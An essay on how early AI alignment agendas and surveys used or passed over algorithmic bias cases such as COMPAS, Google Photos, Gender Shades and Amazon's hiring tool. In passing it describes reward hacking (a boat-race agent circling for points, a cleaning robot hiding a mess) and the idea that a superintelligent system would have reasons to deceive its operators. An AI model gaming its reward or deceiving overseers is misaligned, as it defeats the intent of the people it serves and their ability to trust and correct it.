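# How the AI alignment literature cited or ignored the algorithmic bias cases

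## What were the bias cases, and what counts as citing them?

Algorithmic bias is the unequal treatment of social groups by an automated system. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Both became distinct research subjects during the 2010s, and both deal with software that can harm people without anyone intending it, but largely different groups of researchers studied them. Four cases of algorithmic bias became public between 2015 and 2018. A user reported the Google Photos case, a newsroom reported on the COMPAS risk score, two computer scientists published the *Gender Shades* study of face software, and a news agency reported on a hiring tool at Amazon. Writers on alignment could have drawn on all four, and how far they did depends partly on what counts as a use.

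### The four cases

The Google Photos case dates from 28 June 2015, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). The app had just started to sort users' pictures by content. Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, found that it had labelled photographs of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas", and he complained to Google on Twitter. In the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, a spokeswoman says the company is "appalled and genuinely sorry", and the Google executive Yonatan Zunger promises work on better recognition of dark-skinned faces. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* cites a *Wired* report that Google never solved the problem and instead stopped the software from returning the label. The evidence for the case is one user's photographs and the company's apology,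 neither of which gives an error rate.

*Machine Bias*, which the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica published on 23 May 2016, has far more data behind it. It is about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that the company Northpointe sold to courts and prison authorities as a forecast of who would commit further crimes. Northpointe built the score from 137 questions, none about race, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Reporters used a public records request to get the scores that over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, received in 2013 and 2014. They then checked which of these people faced new charges within two years.

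ProPublica's companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 as low. The reporters treated every score above 4 as a prediction of re-offending and counted the mistakes. The key quantity is the false positive rate, which is the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had scored above 4. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had given scores above 4 to 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants.

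| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, but a higher-risk score (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| New arrest, but a low score (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk scores that a new arrest bore out | 63% | 59% |

After the reporters allowed for criminal history, later re-arrest, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to receive a higher score. Northpointe rejected the analysis. It had room to argue because a higher score meant roughly the same thing for Black and white defendants, as the bottom row of the table shows. Both patterns can hold at once because, on the newsroom's own counts, 51% of the Black defendants in the data were re-arrested, against 39% of the white defendants.

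*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how the newsroom built the dataset behind those counts. The mistake raised the overall two-year re-offending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It barely changes the false positive rates but does affect the figures in the bottom row, so the numbers that favour Northpointe are less reliable than the ones that favour its critics. All these figures also depend on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The reporters and Northpointe both counted new arrests because nobody can count new crimes directly.

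*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) appeared in February 2018 at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. It tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether a face is male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru took official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and by skin type, using a scale from dermatology. The highest error rate was 34.7%, for IBM's software on darker-skinned women. On lighter-skinned men, no product's error rate exceeded 0.8%, and Microsoft's was 0.0%. This gap was not visible in the products' overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. Because photographs from the African parliaments tended to be of lower quality, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits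 alone, where quality was consistent, and found much the same pattern. The study covers only gender classification and leaves the identification of individuals, which is what police use face recognition for, to future work.

On 10 October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had built and abandoned a program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, describes a team in Edinburgh that began work in 2014 and trained its models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Engineers removed those effects but could not be sure that others would not emerge, and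 Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

This is the hardest of the four cases to check because Dastin relied on five anonymous sources and reported no error rates. Besides its gender bias, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. It is therefore debatable whether Amazon ever deployed the tool in the ordinary sense.

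### The two literatures

The alignment literature covers how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, as well as the wider technical work called AI safety. *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), emphasizes a system's objectives more than its capabilities. The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the idea clearly in 2014, writing that a helpful autonomous system must align its values with those of the people around it (quoted in *Position*, 2024). That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, and Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote one of the first research agendas on the subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016), recast such worries as problems for machine learning engineers, and Jan Leike and colleagues wrote another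 agenda in 2018. Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) brought the subject to general readers.

The phrase "what people intend" is imprecise. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes a person's intentions from their desires and values, and argues that a system that only follows expressed intentions may be inadequate. The distinction matters for a case like Amazon's, where the employer's wishes may differ from the applicants' interests.

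The fairness literature is research on discrimination, accountability and transparency in algorithmic systems, and many people call it AI ethics. Its flagship venue is the conference now known as FAccT, which first published *Gender Shades*. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the 224 papers that the conference published from 2018 to 2021 and classed 69% of them as work on fairness. Two of the four cases, COMPAS and *Gender Shades*, were routine material in the field. Of the 75 papers that relied on a ready-made dataset, about 13 (17.3%) used the COMPAS data. In a map of citations around the conference, *Gender Shades* was the most-cited article in the cluster on bias in computer vision.

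Roytburg and Miller (2025) observe in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social systems that carry old inequalities into new software. They count both fields as alignment research in a broad sense, whereas most of the agendas and books listed above use "alignment" only for safety research. The border between the fields is not sharp, since Ji and colleagues include "ethicality" among their four objectives of alignment.

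### Three grades of use

A paper can use a bias case, from lightest to heaviest, as a passing mention, an illustration or evidence, and a bare citation count doesn't distinguish these uses. A passing mention puts the case or its topic in a list or a single clause with no analysis, as in this invented example: "Public worries about AI now include job losses, fake videos and biased risk scores such as COMPAS." An illustration uses the case as an example of a point that would stand without it, as in another invented sentence: "Software can pick up a pattern that nobody wanted, as Amazon's hiring tool did when it marked down women." When the case is evidence, the argument depends on it, as in a third invented sentence: "Amazon's engineers removed the faults they knew of and still could not trust the tool, so patching known faults is not enough to make a system safe."

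One way to tell these uses apart is to remove the case and reread the passage. Without COMPAS, the list of worries is one item shorter. Without Amazon, the sentence about unwanted patterns loses its example but remains a reasonable claim, while the sentence about patching has no support. An author who uses a case as evidence also takes on its weaknesses, so the claim about patching is only as reliable as the memories of five anonymous sources.

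The grade measures the role a case plays in an argument, and it is a poor guide to how much the author cares about discrimination. Even Buolamwini and Gebru cite *Machine Bias* only in a parenthesis, as one of several audits that sorted people by demographic labels. But a fairness researcher who runs an experiment on the COMPAS data uses the case as evidence, even if the paper never discusses any defendant.

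Some texts fall between the grades. An author may include "bias" or "discrimination" in a list of concerns without naming a case, which counts as a passing mention of the topic but not of COMPAS or *Gender Shades*. Another may name a case in the introduction and analyze it in full later, in which case the fuller analysis determines the grade. The hardest thing to establish is that a text never mentions a case, because abstracts and summaries leave out passing mentions, so only the full text or the reference list can settle it.

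### What silence can show

An author's omission of a case is informative only if the author could have known about it. Bostrom, Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 and could not have mentioned any of the four.

| Date | Bias case | Alignment text |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | | Bostrom's *Superintelligence*; Soares and Fallenstein's agenda |
| June 2015 | Google Photos | |
| May 2016 | COMPAS (ProPublica) | |
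| June 2016 | | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| February 2018 | *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru) | |
| October 2018 | Amazon's hiring tool (Dastin) | |
| November 2018 | | Leike and colleagues' agenda |
| October 2019 | | Russell's *Human Compatible* |
| January 2020 | | Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* |
| October 2020 | | Christian's *The Alignment Problem* |
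| October 2023 | | Survey by Ji and colleagues |

Each case counts from the date the public learned of it. Amazon's engineers knew of their problem in 2015, but outsiders could not cite it until Reuters reported it in October 2018. An omission is also easier to excuse if the paper came out soon after the case became public, because the manuscript might already have been close to final. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out about four weeks after the COMPAS investigation, and Leike and colleagues published within six weeks of the Reuters report. Ji and colleagues have less excuse for omissions because they released a fourth version of their survey in February 2024 and so had repeated chances to add cases missing from the first.

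Even the earliest alignment authors had less excuse for ignoring discrimination in general. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study that found face recognition systems of the kind American police use were less accurate on women, Black people and the young. In 2014 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, warned that risk scores might be injecting bias into the courts, a warning ProPublica later quoted. By 2015 the Associated Press and other outlets were covering the controversy over such scores. An alignment author writing in 2014 or 2015 could not have cited *Machine Bias*, but the concern that risk scores might be biased was already public.

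## Did the first AI safety agendas mention discrimination?

An example of racial discrimination by an algorithm appeared in the alignment literature more than four years before ProPublica reported on COMPAS. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, begins with an imaginary bank whose machine learning algorithm discriminates by race when it recommends mortgage applications for approval. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the safety of very advanced AI. The example was in circulation by September 2011, when Pendleton (2011) described it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a post on a personal blog. Cambridge University Press published the chapter online in July 2014, before any of the four bias cases.

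### The imagined mortgage algorithm

In the story, a rejected applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm receives no information about race. Yet its approval rate for Black applicants has been falling steadily. In a test with ten applicants whom human judges consider equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the Black ones.

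Bostrom and Yudkowsky then ask how anyone could find the cause. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, they write, it may be nearly impossible to understand why or how it is judging applicants by race. If it is a decision tree, a simpler model whose rules a person can read, an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or previously lived in very poor areas. Address would then be standing in for race. COMPAS later raised a similar question, since its questionnaire also left out race.

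Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the example to argue for transparency. They argue that when an algorithm takes over work with social consequences that people used to do, it "inherits the social requirements" of that work. These requirements include responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility, predictability and "a tendency to not make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration". They call the list incomplete, but the omission of equal treatment is odd given the opening example.

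Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the mortgage algorithm to illustrate the need for transparency. A few paragraphs later, they describe a seemingly excellent loan application that every bank rejects for reasons nobody can discover, an example that supports transparency just as well without mentioning race. They cite no research on discrimination by algorithms. The only work they cite in the mortgage passage is a statistics textbook, for the point that some models are easier to inspect than others.

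Bostrom and Yudkowsky then turn to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is competent across many domains, and treat its safety as a "qualitatively different class of problem" from the safety of software that does one job. A mortgage algorithm does one job, and they consider the safety issues of such software relatively easy to foresee. Racism comes up again when they discuss the moral status of machines, this time as a comparison for possible discrimination against machines. If two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, they argue, giving them different moral status because one is made of silicon would be similar to racism.

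### Agendas for machines smarter than people

MIRI released its first technical agenda on 23 December 2014, under an earlier title that MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) records. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, ask how to build a system that is smarter than people and reliably pursues beneficial goals. They propose six research topics:

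- how an agent should model a world that it is itself part of
- what makes a decision good
- how to reason about logical claims that there is no time to prove
- how an agent can trust successors more intelligent than itself
- how to build an agent that accepts correction
- how to teach an agent what to value

The main text of Soares and Fallenstein's agenda never mentions discrimination. The word "fairness" appears in a remark about human psychology, where they warn that artificial agents would not automatically acquire "a human sense of fairness, compassion, or conservatism".

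Soares and Fallenstein were writing early, but they also narrowed their subject on purpose. They looked for problems that were "tractable, uncrowded, focused" and too risky to hand over to AI systems, where "focused" meant useful for aligned systems in particular rather than intelligent systems in general. They left out program verification, the mathematical checking of software, because many people were already working on it. They do not apply these tests to discrimination, so any explanation of why they passed over it would be a guess.

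The agenda does touch on whose interests a system should serve. Soares and Fallenstein warn that a superintelligent system under its operators' total control would give a few people unprecedented power, and they say designers should make such systems serve the common interest as well as the operators' wishes. A rejected job applicant could similarly complain, on a much smaller scale, that an employer's software serves only the employer. But Soares and Fallenstein largely set these ethical questions aside and return to the technical ones.

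They rely heavily on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published earlier in 2014. They take from it three ideas about hypothetical machines: the definition of superintelligence, the prediction that such a system would by default have reasons to deceive its operators, and the problem of getting a machine to learn values.

MIRI's second agenda (Taylor et al., 2016) dealt with more familiar technology. It explores eight research areas for aligning advanced machine learning systems, some of which already interested the wider machine learning community. The project's leader explained the agenda to a general audience in a 2016 talk, reproduced in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The project's goal was to learn how to train a smarter-than-human system to carry out a large task such as curing cancer or building a million houses. The talk covers six things that could go wrong, and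 discrimination is not one of them.

One of the six comes close, however. The speaker says a classifier trained on pictures of house cats and dogs may have no way to infer that wild cats are cats, so it ought to report that the picture is ambiguous and ask a person. A similar gap can open when software learns from pictures of some groups of people more than others, but the talk doesn't extend the example to people. For a present-day error, the speaker chose a well-known laboratory result in which researchers altered a picture of a panda very slightly and a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. The Google Photos error was a year old by then. It involved ordinary snapshots taken by Alciné, whereas the researchers had tampered with the panda picture. Still, it was a famous case of a consumer product confidently mislabelling an image, and the speaker used the laboratory example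 instead.

### *Research Priorities* and its list of ethical questions

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016) also leaves out discrimination. This omission is harder to understand than MIRI's, because the article covers the near-term effects of AI on jobs, law and ethics as well as the long-term danger of superintelligence. It first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, and an earlier draft was the basis for an open letter that collected over 8,000 signatures.

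Race comes up once, in passing, in a discussion of the labour market. Russell and colleagues write that automation may make incomes more unequal and that the disparity "may fall disproportionately along lines of race, class, and gender". They recommend research on the consequences. The passage is about who loses work to machines, and they never ask whether a machine treats two similar people differently.

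Discrimination would have fit naturally in Russell and colleagues' list of legal and ethical questions, which has five items: liability for self-driving cars, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists. The item on machine ethics asks how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against a near-certain and expensive loss of property. Under privacy, they ask about surveillance cameras and the right to privacy, but not whether the software behind the cameras works equally well on everyone. They also name finance and insurance among the markets that AI could disrupt by predicting human behaviour, but don't discuss how those predictions would treat people applying for loans or insurance. They do say that their lists are only examples.

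Discrimination fits more easily into the technical half of the article than the ethical half. One of the technical half's four research areas is validity, which Russell and colleagues sum up in the question "Did I build the right system?" A system fails on validity if it meets its formal requirements but still behaves in ways that people find highly undesirable. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again. By their definition, a risk score would also fail if it met its formal requirement of predicting arrests but its mistakes mainly harmed one group, though they do not discuss scores for people.

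*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion document with many contributors at the Future of Life Institute, repeats the sentence about race, class and gender and the same five legal and ethical items. It adds a series of questions about past job losses, including whether they were concentrated in particular periods, industries or places. None of these questions is about race or gender, even though the sentence on disparity appears just above.

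### What *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* includes

On 24 June 2015 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, published a blog essay on long-term and short-term challenges to AI safety. Alciné's complaint about Google Photos came four days later, so the essay could not have mentioned it or the other three cases. The following year Steinhardt co-wrote a much more widely read agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which credits his essay as an inspiration. The paper appeared on 21 June 2016, and a revised version followed on 25 July. His five co-authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley.

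They wanted to move the discussion of AI safety away from superintelligence, which they thought could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions", and towards practical problems in modern machine learning. Their subject is accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other errors in implementation. The five problems are:

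- side effects, where a system damages things its objective ignores
- reward hacking, where it scores well without doing what the designer meant
- scalable oversight, where checking its work properly is too expensive to do often
- safe exploration, where it must learn without trying anything disastrous
- distributional shift, where it meets situations unlike its training data

An imaginary office-cleaning robot illustrates all five. For example, it might knock over a vase to finish faster, or cover a mess instead of cleaning it up.

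"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions fairness on its first page, in a list of public concerns about AI that also covers privacy, security, economics and military uses. Amodei and colleagues write that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", but that their paper is about "another class of problem", accidents. Their definition of an accident does not exclude fairness problems. The Google Photos error was unintended and harmful, so it seems to fit. COMPAS is harder to place because Northpointe denied that the score had gone wrong at all. The boundary between accidents and fairness therefore seems to follow the division between research communities more closely than it follows the paper's definition.

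Fairness comes up again near the end, in a review of related work. Amodei and colleagues describe several groups that study AI safety, then list six further topics, including fairness, each with one question and a set of references.

| Topic | Question | References |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | How can machine learning on sensitive data protect privacy? | 2 |
| Fairness | How can we prevent systems from discriminating? | 6 |
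| Security | What can a malicious adversary do to a system? | 6 |
| Abuse | How can we stop people from using systems to harm others? | 1 |
| Transparency | How can we understand what complicated systems do? | 4 |
| Policy | How should we predict and respond to economic and social effects? | 4 |

Six of 170 references is a small share, about 3.5%, but no other topic in the table has more, and the paper is mainly about other problems. It is more telling to compare this with the paper's coverage of the "futurist community", Amodei and colleagues' term for the academics and non-profits who worry about superintelligence. That community gets a paragraph of five sentences and eleven references, although Amodei and colleagues note that its work had so far paid little attention to modern machine learning. The paper gives a single question to the work of fairness researchers, who were already studying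 the software that banks, courts and employers might use.

The six references show that Amodei and colleagues knew the field, or at least knew where to look. The oldest is a 2008 paper on discrimination-aware data mining by Pedreshi, Ruggieri and Turini, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky could have cited too. Others are *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, and papers from 2013 and 2015 on teaching classifiers to be fair. The sixth, a 2016 paper on hiring by Ifeoma Ajunwa and colleagues, is about predicting and preventing "disparate impact", a legal term for when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group. A reader who followed that reference would have learned about biased hiring software more than two years before Reuters reported on Amazon's tool.

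### What it leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not cite ProPublica's *Machine Bias* or mention COMPAS. It appeared only four weeks after the ProPublica investigation, but Amodei and colleagues were still working on the references during that time. They give 13 June 2016, three weeks after the investigation, as the date they consulted two of the blogs they cite, and at least three of the preprints they list date from that June. The revised version came out nine weeks after the investigation and still does not cite it. They therefore had time to add COMPAS, and either did not know of the case or did not think it belonged in the paper.

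The six authors also had a year to notice the Google Photos case, and three of them worked at Google. The paper mentions face recognition once, in a footnote explaining the difference between security and abuse, where the example is a criminal who tries to fool a face recognition system. The footnote does not mention that the system might fail an innocent person because of their skin colour.

The discussion of distributional shift comes closest to addressing unequal treatment. Amodei and colleagues warn that a system facing unfamiliar inputs can be confidently wrong, and that such errors "can be harmful or offensive". Their examples are a wrong medical diagnosis and offensive text from a language model. They could have cited Google Photos as a real case of a classifier making an offensive error. They also propose training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and testing whether its confidence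 matches its accuracy on noisy and accented speech, where they note that existing recognisers do badly and are usually overconfident. A recogniser that fails on some accents serves some people worse than others, but the paper lists accents alongside background noise as a source of difficult data.

### Systems that only make recommendations

Amodei and colleagues argue that safety research will matter more as AI systems become more autonomous. In a remark that bears directly on COMPAS, they write that systems that "simply output a recommendation to human users", such as speech systems, usually have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". They contrast these with machines that control industrial processes, which can do damage that people may be unable to correct or oversee.

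By the remark's reasoning, COMPAS should have limited potential for harm, because it only makes recommendations and a judge or another official decides what to do with the score. But that person may be badly placed to notice errors. A judge sees one defendant at a time and can't tell from a single score of 7 whether the software makes more mistakes about Black defendants than white ones. ProPublica needed thousands of cases to find the gap. The user of a speech system can usually tell when it has misheard a word, but the user of a risk score may never learn that it was wrong, and the mistake harms someone else.

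Bostrom and Yudkowsky had already given another reason to doubt the safeguard. Their mortgage algorithm also makes recommendations, and they point out that letting officials override an algorithm may not help much. An official who wrongly overrides the system will take the blame personally, while one who follows it can blame the system. On this account, people in the loop will tend to follow the recommendations, including the mistaken ones. Amodei and colleagues do not answer this objection, though it appeared in a chapter by two of the best-known writers on AI risk.

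Amodei and colleagues do qualify their remark with "typically" and "relatively", however, and they add that safety problems can exist without greater autonomy. They are explaining why the danger will grow, and it's reasonable to think that a judge who reads a score has more chance to intervene than a technician watching a fast industrial process. ProPublica's error rates also describe only the scores, not how many defendants a judge would have treated differently without them. But the COMPAS case does undermine the assumption that a human decision-maker is enough to keep the harm small. They make a similar assumption about existing products. When they discuss advertising software that gets caught in a feedback loop, the damage they mention is "a temporary loss of revenue".

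### The case for the authors

Amodei and colleagues include fairness in a list of six topics and credit research on all six with "both urgency and great promise." They expect "fruitful intersection" with their own problems and write that many of the six are closely related to accidents or overlap with them, although they do not say whether fairness is one of the many. This was an invitation to fairness researchers, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later wrote a reply to the paper.

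*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not use the word "urgency" for its own five problems. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) calls them "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". On that view, fairness was a pressing problem that other people were already working on, and accidents were a future problem that needed more researchers. This is a coherent reason for giving fairness one line in a paper about accidents, but a weaker reason for leaving out COMPAS and Google Photos, because the paper's stated aim was to ground the discussion in practical issues and both cases involved software in use.

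"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also concedes in its conclusion that people have handled many current safety problems with "ad hoc fixes or case-by-case rules", but argues that more autonomous systems will need something better. The Google Photos case would have supported that argument, since blocking the offending label was an ad hoc fix.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* supports fairness research and treats it as urgent, but none of the three posts announcing the paper mentions fairness or discrimination. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) describes accident prevention as making sure that AI systems "do what people actually want them to do" and lists the paper's five problems. Olah's post explains the same five using the cleaning robot and a factory floor. At the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, praised the paper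 as relevant to both near-term and long-term safety, "from cleaning robots to higher-stakes applications".

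## Which later alignment agendas, surveys and reports named the cases?

Four months after Amodei and colleagues separated fairness from accidents, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) included two of the bias cases, the Google Photos error and a racist risk score, in a timeline of AI failures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, writes in the paper that he coined the phrase "AI Safety" in 2010. His co-author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, seems to be a joke about the company's spelling software.

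Two documents from 2018 did not use these examples. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Six months later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to train systems to follow their users' intentions. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction and explained why they set fairness aside.

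| Document | Date | Bias cases or related material | Grade of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy and Spellchecker | October 2016 | Google Photos; a recidivism score, almost certainly COMPAS | Passing mention of both |
| Everitt and colleagues | May 2018 | No case; a reference to an IBM page on bias | Passing mention of the topic, in the references only |
| Leike and colleagues | November 2018 | No case in the main text | None |
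| Critch and Krueger | June 2020 | Fairness, as an example of a "non-safety" issue | Passing mention of the topic |

The last three rows are not independent judgements. Tom Everitt co-wrote both 2018 documents. David Krueger worked on the reward modelling paper as an intern at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and later co-wrote the 2020 report with Andrew Critch, who had co-written MIRI's second agenda.

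### Racism on a timeline of AI failures

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker took their examples from media reports. They included only failures of the intelligence that a system was supposed to show, excluded hacking, and listed only the first occurrence of each kind of failure, which gave them sixteen entries. The earliest, from 1959, is the General Problem Solver, a program that could not solve real-world problems. Ten date from 2015 and 2016, including image-tagging software that classified Black people as gorillas, an "AI designed to predict recidivism" that "acted racist", and a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter.

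Neither of the two entries on bias cases names the product, so searching the timeline for "Google Photos" or "COMPAS" finds nothing. One entry's footnote links to a July 2015 *Huffington Post* article about Google. The other's links to an article on the news site Gawker about a program that judges use to predict future crimes. Given the entry's year, the program is almost certainly COMPAS, which ProPublica investigated in May 2016. The same Gawker link also appears under the entry for the 2010 stock market crash, where it doesn't belong.

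Both cases count as passing mentions, since each gets one line and no analysis. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker see an exponential trend in the timeline as a whole and use it to predict that failures will become more frequent and more serious. Without the two bias cases, eight of the remaining fourteen entries would still fall in 2015 and 2016, so the trend does not depend on them. The trend is weak evidence in any case, because a list drawn from media reports partly tracks how much journalists write about AI. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also admit that they could have extended the list "almost infinitely" under a looser definition of failure.

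They derive a general rule from the timeline: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." Google Photos fits, because Google designed it to recognise what was in a picture and it got the picture wrong. COMPAS fits badly, because ProPublica's complaint was about how its mistakes were distributed between groups. A system can do X about as well for two groups and still harm one of them more, and the rule doesn't cover that kind of harm.

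One of their forecasts, made two years before Reuters reported the Amazon case, was that employee screening software "will be systematically biased and thus hire low performers". Both parts of the forecast match Dastin's account of Amazon's tool, which had already gone wrong, though not publicly, when the paper appeared. But the forecast describes only the harm to the employer, who ends up with poor workers, and doesn't mention the applicants whom the software rejects.

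The paper's introduction takes a similar view of who gets hurt. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mention market crashes, accidents with self-driving cars and chatbots that turned racist, and warn that once general AI arrives, "hurt feelings will be the least of our concerns". That phrase is a poor description of the harm from a mistaken risk score, which can count against a defendant in court, though it may be fair for an offensive chatbot.

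Even so, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's reasoning gives bias a firmer place in AI safety than Amodei and colleagues gave it. They treat a general AI as a superset of all narrow systems and conclude that it will have all the failures of narrow systems, along with new and worse ones. If that is right, discrimination remains a safety problem however capable the technology becomes. They also place a racist score and a possible threat to humanity on a single scale of severity.

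### A literature review with one reference to bias

Everitt and colleagues dated their review 22 May 2018, one day short of two years after ProPublica published *Machine Bias*. The review does not mention COMPAS, Google Photos or *Gender Shades* in its text or reference list. Reuters had not yet reported on Amazon. The review cites four works that Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote, but not his timeline.

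The review's subject partly explains the omission, since the bias cases all involve software that does one job and the review is about machines that could do almost anything. But the authors often illustrate the dangers of AGI with software that does one job. Their main example of a misspecified objective is a program meant to win a boat race in a video game. Its designers rewarded it for something slightly different from winning, and it learned to go in circles and crash into obstacles. They also cite companies that maximise profit and cause pollution as a less extreme version of a machine that pursues its goal at everyone's expense. A risk score that predicts arrests instead of crimes would have been no further from AGI than these examples.

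For further examples of badly chosen objectives, they refer readers to Gwern's page "The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend". It discusses a popular story about a vision system that was supposed to recognise tanks but learned to recognise the backgrounds of the photographs instead. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had used the same story, without any caveat, as their first example of a system that learns the wrong thing. Some safety researchers were therefore illustrating their central worry with an anecdote that others knew to be doubtful, while ProPublica's COMPAS data were publicly available.

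In their review, Everitt and colleagues group the field's open problems into clusters, including one called "societal consequences". They describe these consequences as legal, economic, political and military, and say that only the Future of Life Institute's agenda, *Research Priorities* by Russell and colleagues, is broad enough to cover them. A newcomer who used the review as a guide to the social side of AI safety would therefore have gone to another document that omits discrimination by algorithms.

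The review's only reference to bias is in a section on public policy. It cites Intel and IBM to show that companies influence policy through their public statements, and the IBM source is a web page on bias in AI. The review lists 20 February 2018 as the access date, the same month that Buolamwini and Gebru published their results on IBM's software. It uses the page only as an example of corporate policy and does not tell readers what the page is about.

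The policy section also mentions the European Union's new transparency requirements for algorithmic decisions, which it classes as experimental regulation. It notes the founding of a conference on AI, ethics and society, but does not mention the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, which had published *Gender Shades* three months earlier.

The review does use the word "biases", but in the psychologist's sense of systematic errors of judgement. Everitt and colleagues discuss inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers what a person wants from what they do. The technique assumes that people act sensibly on their goals, so when people make such errors, the machine may infer the wrong goal. Amazon's engineers ran into a related problem with learning from human behaviour when they trained their models on ten years of résumés. The review discusses people who fail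 to act on their preferences, but it doesn't consider people whose preferences are themselves unfair, which a machine would reproduce if it inferred them perfectly.

### One agent and one user

Leike and colleagues observe that most useful tasks, unlike games, do not come with a score. They propose training a reward model on a user's feedback about what an AI system does, so that the model learns to predict what the user would approve of. The system then trains to earn as much predicted approval as possible. For tasks too complicated for a person to judge alone, such as writing a novel, they suggest using simpler systems as assistants that summarise the plot or check the style. They call this recursive reward modelling because each generation of systems helps the user evaluate the next.

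They define the alignment problem as creating agents that act "in accordance with the user's intentions", and they consider only one agent and one user. They explicitly set aside the questions of whose preferences a system should follow and how to weigh different people's preferences against each other. They grant that these questions have "obvious importance", but argue that their method would work under any ethical view if people supplied enough feedback.

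This restriction matters more for some cases than for others. The user of a hiring program is the employer and the user of COMPAS is a court, so the intentions of applicants and defendants don't count towards whether the system is aligned. Under this definition, a program that marked down women would be aligned if the employer wanted that. Amazon did not, and its engineers tried to remove the effect, so its tool would count as misaligned even on the narrow definition. But the paper came out soon after the Reuters report, so it is understandable that it doesn't mention the tool.

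Leike and colleagues write that misaligned objectives are already common in machine learning. Their examples are the standard quality measures for machine translation and computer-generated images, which researchers use as proxies for real quality and which lead to bad results when systems optimise them directly. They do not mention COMPAS here, although the case had been public for two and a half years. Its use of re-arrest as a proxy for re-offending would have been an obvious further example, with consequences outside the laboratory.

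Their list of outcomes that an agent must never cause has a similar gap. It covers an assistant that writes an email it shouldn't have, a robot that injures someone and a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients. The main text mentions fairness once, in a list of concepts that a capable agent might already have learned, which would make teaching easier. The paper uses "bias" only as a technical term for the assumptions or errors built into a statistical model.

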